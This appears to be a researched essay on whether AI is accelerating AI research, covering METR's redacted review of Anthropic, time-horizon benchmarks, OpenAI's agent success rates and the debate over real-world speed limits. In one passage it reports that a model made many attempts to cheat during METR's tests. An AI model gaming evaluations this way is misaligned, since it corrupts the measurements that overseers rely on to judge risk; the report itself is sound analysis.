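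METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic was using AI heavily in its research, and METR considers the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR also had data on staff numbers and on who contributed to which advances, which could help it judge how much of the acceleration came from hiring. But readers can't derive the 80% figure from the evidence in the public version.

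If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, METR's lower figure, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.24 times. If it rose to 3 times, METR's higher figure, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times. These calculations treat 80% as exact, though METR says it is very uncertain.

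METR's team had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research usually has diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on compute, so a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's forecasts therefore gave it little reason to read an acceleration into ambiguous data.

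Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting human researchers rather than making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is relevant to the compute objection, but METR has little confidence in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

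### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on what Anthropic removed.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal. Even the full data might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

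Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he confirmed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

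This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods that produced the speed-up. It applies less clearly to evidence about how large the speed-up was, though METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

A sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions and supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

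Some critics also question METR's independence, because it can only do this kind of study if AI companies cooperate. METR accepts no payment from the companies, but they let it use their models for free. One co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the work. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. These connections don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they matter more than usual when readers can't check the data.

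### Had Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic monitors whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x.

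METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's work and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

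In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still did not find a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This is compatible with METR's central estimate, because if AI caused 80% of a doubling, its own contribution was a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR's full range runs from well below twofold to clearly above it. METR was also describing a later month, October, and had data on newer models.

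A threshold of exactly 2 is awkward to apply when the plausible range for the speedup runs from about 1.2 to 2.6. A speedup of 1.8 is about as dangerous as one of 2.1, but the difference could determine whether Anthropic reports that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why 26% of the work and a twofold speed-up can both be right

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in Claude's judgement could affect the index.

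The various figures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate of pace | How fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast in October |
| Anthropic's threshold | Whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace | Not reached, according to Anthropic in September |
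| R&D Automation Index | The share of research and development that Claude leads | 26% in August |
| Anthropic's staff polls | How productive people feel with AI | About 12 times as productive in October |

A large share of automated work can produce a surprisingly small speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instant without changing the rest. The project still takes 20 days, so it runs only 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law:

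speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part.

| Share of the original time that AI affects | AI does that part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15x | 1.31x | 1.35x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.82x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.57x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

If the 26% in Anthropic's index were a share of time, automating it completely would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead. If Claude also made the other 74% about a third faster, the overall speed-up would be 1.8 times. The index and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, although this calculation can't show that either is correct.

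The last column also shows that going from 80% to 95% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 20. However, the tasks that humans still do may be the hardest to automate.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order. They might instead use AI to try many more ideas at once, or work on different problems.

### Why staff overestimate their own gains

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not translate directly into a gain for the company.

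Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it could be consistent with METR's estimate. If people spend 55% of a project's time working and the rest waiting for experiments, making their work 12 times faster only doubles the overall pace.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had used a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before research was fully automated.

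In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic details of another survey, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. The wording can make a large difference to the answers. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in *value*, meaning what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. A researcher who uses AI to produce ten charts in the time that one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but the gain in value is much smaller if only one of them was worth making.

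METR's best-known evidence that self-reports are unreliable comes from a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR reported in a February 2026 follow-up that developers from the original trial seemed to take about 18% less time with AI. The plausible range was 38% less time to 9% more, so the follow-up did not clearly establish a gain. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time, with a range that also included no gain.

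The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some avoided submitting tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR decided it needed a different design. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will give it up for an experiment, so researchers lose their best way to measure its effect while the answer becomes more important.

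The trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed, but it doesn't show how large the error is now. If people had exaggerated a reported 12-fold gain by a factor of five, the real gain would be 2.4-fold, which is still large.

### A smaller acceleration at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure for the whole field, 14 points a year since late 2024.

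METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas OpenAI got its 17% by comparing itself with the whole field over a partly overlapping period. The 17% is also an average since August 2025, so it could hide a recent acceleration. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace, and it is closer to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models.

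OpenAI's staff were using AI much more than before, whatever the effect on overall progress. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up from about $1,500 in September. The most active tenth each used about $23,000 worth or more a day. Agents' combined working time had risen from about 4 hours per researcher each day to about 46. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

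They were also getting better results, as the agents' success rates show:

| Length or type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve users | 25% |

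OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Agents' low success rate at building training environments is a problem for Patel's forecast that automated engineers will soon produce vast numbers of them. Agents that fail at most attempts can still save time if people can check their work quickly.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers were about 40% of their team or about 30% of its compute. People may answer more carefully when they have to consider a sacrifice than when they are asked how much faster they feel. If six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10 ÷ 6). If a team with agents can do as well on 70% of its compute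 as it would on all of it without them, adding agents is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. Both figures are far below 12, although the staff were still guessing about a situation they had not experienced.

OpenAI had warned in its September report on research acceleration that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments. It said people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

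### Can AI do the research as well as the engineering?

OpenAI's staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas and said AI helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising research directions, though one doubted this would last long.

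Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents six days to work on the research questions from two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents had no published answers to find. The papers' authors, who had already spent a long time on the same questions, then graded the results. Researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agents work on the same questions as human researchers without seeing their answers.

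The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed the engineering but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. This fits the OpenAI staff's description of AI as more reliable at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing. Benchmarks often miss this weakness because they supply a well-defined task and a way to check the answer.

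Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both of two independent ones a quarter of the time. The authors knew the subject better than anyone, but people who have answered a question their own way may also be harder to convince that another approach is good. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, so a new trial with more papers would be a much better guide to the systems METR was studying in October.

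## Do high test scores show that AI can do the real work?

High test scores show that AI can do work that closely resembles the test. They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to specify, hard to grade, or where mistakes have serious consequences, which includes much of AI research. In November 2026, METR's tests indicated that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about a week. But Ramez Naam, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, calculated that AI could reliably complete only tasks that take people 9 to 16 minutes. The two estimates are based on different measurements, which could explain much of this gap but probably not all of it.

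### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks that require the skills of software engineers and researchers. METR paid skilled people to attempt the tasks. They knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the particular task, much like a contractor on the first day. METR defines a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeeded.

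METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If k is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed on a third of 32-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be four hours. METR measured something close to this for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours.

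A horizon of 16 hours means that the AI can do about half of the METR tasks that take people 16 hours, though it may finish them much sooner than a person would. It doesn't mean that AI can do half of all work that takes people that long, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and many jobs are not.

Task length was a good predictor of whether AI agents succeeded. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents failed more often because they struggled to string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for a single step. At the time, agents could not reliably do the computer work of a remote executive assistant.

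### From two seconds to a working week

METR (2026) re-tested 14 models in January on a larger suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The table's values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release. METR later corrected a modelling error that had raised recent values by up to about a quarter, and the table does not include that correction.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
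| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a new set of tests, with longer and more open-ended tasks than before. METR published these updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week figure reached the public partly through news reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months from The Information.

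That is one of several competing estimates of the doubling time. The last column of the next table shows when a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, if it kept growing at each rate.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | September 2029 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | September 2028 |
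| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | January 2028 |
| November 2026 update, as reported | 3.6 months | 10x | May 2028 |

The choice of trend moves the date by 20 months. Analysts who start the trend in 2019 assume that recent progress is part of one long trend. Those who start it in 2024 assume that progress sped up around then, perhaps because reasoning models arrived, and that the faster pace will last. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning is about to become much more expensive, the fast period could end soon.

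### Why METR distrusts its highest readings

METR warned in May, on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

A test also loses precision when a model passes most of it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of the tasks, so METR had few failures to estimate its limit from. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended up to 60 hours. In a progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models.

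The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Because GPT-4 is the earlier model, these revisions make the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more attempts to cheat than for any other public model in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted those attempts.

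Longer tasks fix the saturation problem, at least for a while, but timing people on them is very expensive. Having two specialists complete each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. METR's November suite therefore includes tasks whose length was estimated rather than timed, and any error in those estimates directly affects the horizon.

### The case for extrapolating the trend

The AI Futures Project has called METR's task-length series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so their trends end when models reach it. Task length has no obvious maximum, and people can relate it to jobs. The tasks also use the software and engineering skills that an AI company would want to automate first.

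The trend also has a good record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra recalled expecting the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five. If the November reading of a working week is right, the horizon was near the top of her range by then, although METR had changed the tasks.

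Forecasters can also estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the field's recent pace of 14 points a year, this gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's. Benjamin Todd similarly used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. These estimates aren't fully independent support, because both measures draw on benchmarks with clear right answers.

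Predicting automated research from AI's progress on long software tasks requires assuming that AI will also develop the taste to choose what to pursue. Zvi Mowshowitz says many people see taste as the main remaining limit. Someone could accept METR's chart and still doubt that taste will improve as fast as the ability to complete long software tasks.

None of the four trends reaches a time horizon of one working year before 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore requires either faster growth or a researcher that can do the job with a shorter horizon. The group expects AI to speed up progress and research taste to improve, so a straight line on METR's chart only partly supports its forecast.

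### Naam's case against the charts

In his November essay, Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the tasks METR tests but argues they badly misrepresent AI's ability to do real research. OpenAI had published success rates for internal tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind published similar data when it released Gemini Argon. From these data, Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

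He estimates that horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The gap would be larger without that adjustment.

A hundredfold gap would matter little if it stayed constant, because it would be a delay of about seven doublings, or roughly two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have under the scenario or the METR trend. This claim depends on OpenAI's data, because Google has published data for only one period.

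### What OpenAI measured

The September data in OpenAI's report on research acceleration come from real requests that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The company estimated how long each task would take a person but did not time anyone.

OpenAI's two reports treat human help differently. In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI explains that the main November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two series don't form a single trend.

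| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's November figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite, the same for every model | Whatever researchers gave to agents that month |
| Length | Timed for skilled newcomers, or estimated | Estimated |
| Success | A scoring rule for each task | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Human help | None | None |

Much of the gap could come from whose working time is measured. METR times newcomers, who have to learn their way around a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in that exact area might finish it up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task that METR would label ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whose time the estimates refer to.

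Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the success rate one picks. METR's type of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two published figures for March and the two for October, using 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
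| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. This is a rough calculation from two points, and it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, so the match with his 16 minutes may be partly luck. Even so, the same results can support both his claim of slow progress and the claim that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks.

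The 50% and 80% horizons can diverge when success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent that could do three-quarters of all kinds of task at any length, and could never do the rest, would have an unlimited 50% horizon but no 80% horizon at all.

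### How much of Naam's argument survives?

Three points weaken Naam's argument. OpenAI observed in its September report that staff were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. If people give better agents harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. The *AI 2027* team also expected performance on real work to lag behind benchmark scores, as Naam says. And the team's latest dates depend mostly on METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, so they would still have their main basis even if the horizon charts were seriously flawed.

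Staff reactions also suggest that the agents are more useful than a 16-minute horizon implies. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. The poll was small, and the respondents had chosen to work at an AI company, but so many of them would be unlikely to prefer an assistant that could handle only 15-minute tasks.

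Other evidence strengthens his argument. Researchers probably avoid giving agents work they expect them to fail at, which would raise the success rate. OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes in September, and these are common in research. Its staff reported that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

How capable OpenAI's agents sound depends heavily on how the company words its announcements. In September it said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. In October its agents failed about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone. Both can be true, because the September claim is about what an agent can do with direction and the October figure is an average across everything people asked for.

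Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of real project that a company can hand to AI without checking the work. But his comparison does not show that the trend is inaccurate about the direction or rough speed of improvement. Naam wrote in September that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. A fair test would run the same agents on the same real tasks and time people on a sample of those tasks.

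### Tests favour work that is easy to grade

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. Scores may therefore rise faster than ability at work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

METR's November tests included some work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results are consistent with those of the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering but failed at the research.

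SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, using automatic tests to check each fix. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected about half of the fixes that had passed, because the code was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some human contributions, so not all of these rejections can be blamed on AI. Still, a model that passes 80% of the automatic tests may produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time.

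An AI model can score very high on a science benchmark and still do poorly on research tasks. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that are difficult even for people with doctorates. GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, so OpenAI built a harder test called FrontierScience. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on its olympiad-style questions but only 25% on its research tasks, according to The Decoder.

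The rise in GPQA scores did reflect a real gain. OpenAI said that scientists were using its models to search the literature and work through proofs, sometimes finishing in hours what had taken days or weeks. But a score of 92% on GPQA didn't mean that a model could do 92% of a scientist's work, or even the quarter that its FrontierScience score might suggest, since FrontierScience is also only a test. GPT-5.2 is an old model by now, and its successors are much stronger, but we still can't tell from a nearly perfect score on one test how far a model is from doing well on the next.

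Saturation can also lead people to underestimate progress. Once every leading model scores above 90% on a test, further improvement hardly shows in the scores, and people may wrongly think that AI has stopped improving.

### An average hides rare but costly errors

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The system would finish about 36% of such jobs (0.95^20). To finish 90%, it would have to get about 99.5% of steps right. That improvement would add less than five percentage points to its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it would raise the share of jobs finished from about 36% to 90%.

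The same arithmetic helps explain how horizons can double so often. Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5% raises the chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to 60%, and doubles the number of steps the system has a 50% chance of completing, from about 14 to 27. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the steps aren't fully independent. Still, forecasters who extrapolate horizons have good reason to take small gains in reliability seriously.

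Businesses often need success rates much higher than 50% or 80%. On the curve described earlier, with k at 1, a model that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Present tests cannot measure 99% reliability well. Doing so would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

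The cost of a mistake matters as much as how often it happens. Suppose an agent saves a firm $10 on each purchase it handles correctly and loses $2,000 when it buys the wrong thing. At 99% accuracy, the firm saves $990 and loses $2,000 on every hundred purchases. It comes out ahead only if the agent makes fewer than one mistake in about 200 purchases.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan compared AI tools that write research reports with agents that shop online. He found the research tools more useful because a flawed report does little harm, whereas an agent that acts in the world can make expensive mistakes. He thinks benchmarks alone capture this difference poorly.

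The right success rate therefore depends on the job. An AI company can run an agent ten times on a piece of code and keep the version that passes its tests, so a 50% horizon may be a reasonable guide to how much AI helps there. It is a poor guide for a hospital or for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

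## Do real-world learning and slow adoption set a speed limit?

Firms are adopting AI far more slowly than developers are improving it, and programmers who write much more code with AI have released only somewhat more software. This supports half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for a speed limit. There is less evidence for the other half, that AI cannot acquire some abilities until people use it for real work. Even if both halves are right, AI could still advance very quickly inside a few companies, which many catastrophe forecasters fear.

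### What AI can learn and how fast people use it

The claim about capability concerns how AI learns to handle rare cases. An agent that books travel, for example, has to cope with cancelled connections, misspelled names and websites that crash after taking the payment. In his 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle such cases without special code, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers then have to wait for the data, and customers may refuse to use the system while it is still making mistakes.

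In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why developers can't collect this experience just once. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry and, for complex work, in each organisation. Hospitals and firms may also be unwilling or legally unable to share their data with AI companies. New scientific knowledge can take even longer to acquire, because testing a drug or an economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies probably won't let AI developers expand rapidly.

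Chess has none of these problems. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after only hours of playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and a lost game harms nobody.

Slow adoption would matter even if AI had nothing left to learn. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing their old power source with electricity. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

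Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which was more complex, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

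The two limits can reinforce each other, since a system that few people use has little experience to learn from. But each needs its own evidence. Offices might take years to adopt a system that already works, while one that needs years of practice might spread quickly once it is ready.

### Cotra's replies

Cotra asked whether transfer learning, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another, might mean that AI needs much less real-world practice than Narayanan expects. Developers can generate almost unlimited practice in games, code and simulations. She imagined that 10 million rounds of video games might cut the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

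Her numbers were only an illustration, but they show how much the time needed to collect data depends on transfer. A law firm that produces 100 useful examples a day would need 274 years to produce 10 million, but 100 days to produce 10,000. A thousand such firms could produce 10 million in 100 days if they were willing to pool their data and their work was similar enough.

Cotra also doubted that developers would have to improve reliability slowly, one type of error at a time. AI might be unreliable mainly because it is still bad at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If those abilities reached human level, AI could become more reliable at many jobs at once. Narayanan agreed that the gap between capability and reliability doesn't logically have to last long, but he expected it to. He had seen no sign that more compute alone would close it.

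Her second reply was that AI companies might train their systems largely through internal use. They could focus on speeding up their own research, sell just enough to keep going, and postpone difficult products, such as a good personal assistant, until better AI made them easy. The outside world would then see few effects until very late. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He also thought companies had already put much more work into products than they had hoped to.

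The large revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support him on the last point, since neither company is neglecting its customers. But an AI company is itself a real organisation with real tasks and unwritten knowledge, so AI can learn AI research there even if Narayanan is right about how it learns. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that edit entire files. Many of the mistakes in such work waste only some computing time. The limit on learning is therefore probably weakest for AI research, the job that matters most to an intelligence explosion, although practice at it wouldn't necessarily teach a system to run a hospital.

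Cotra still objected that the date when AI takes over the last job depends on the most cautious users, in fields such as medicine and law. She was more worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially from harmful uses, which regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain in the same way. Narayanan agreed that people will face massive risks long before AI automates everything, but he argued that they already face many of those risks, such as pandemics, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to them.

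### Why self-driving cars took two decades

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the limit on real-world learning. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data, which engineers use to improve the software further. Repeating this cycle took more than 20 years because safety concerns limited how much companies could expand testing in each round. Companies that went faster often did badly. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures.

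The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contains a direct reply, written largely by Scott Alexander. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so any fixed limit on how fast something can learn to drive must allow at least that speed. Alexander concludes that today's AI learns slowly because it uses data inefficiently, and he expects developers to improve its data efficiency along with everything else. He sees no reason for improvement to stop at the human level, especially as people differ enormously in how much practice they need.

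The teenager also illustrates Cotra's point about transfer, because a 16-year-old has spent years watching traffic and judging distances before the first lesson. But learning to drive is a separate problem from proving that one drives safely. Examiners can pass a teenager after a short test because they know what human drivers are like, whereas they know much less about how a new AI system might fail.

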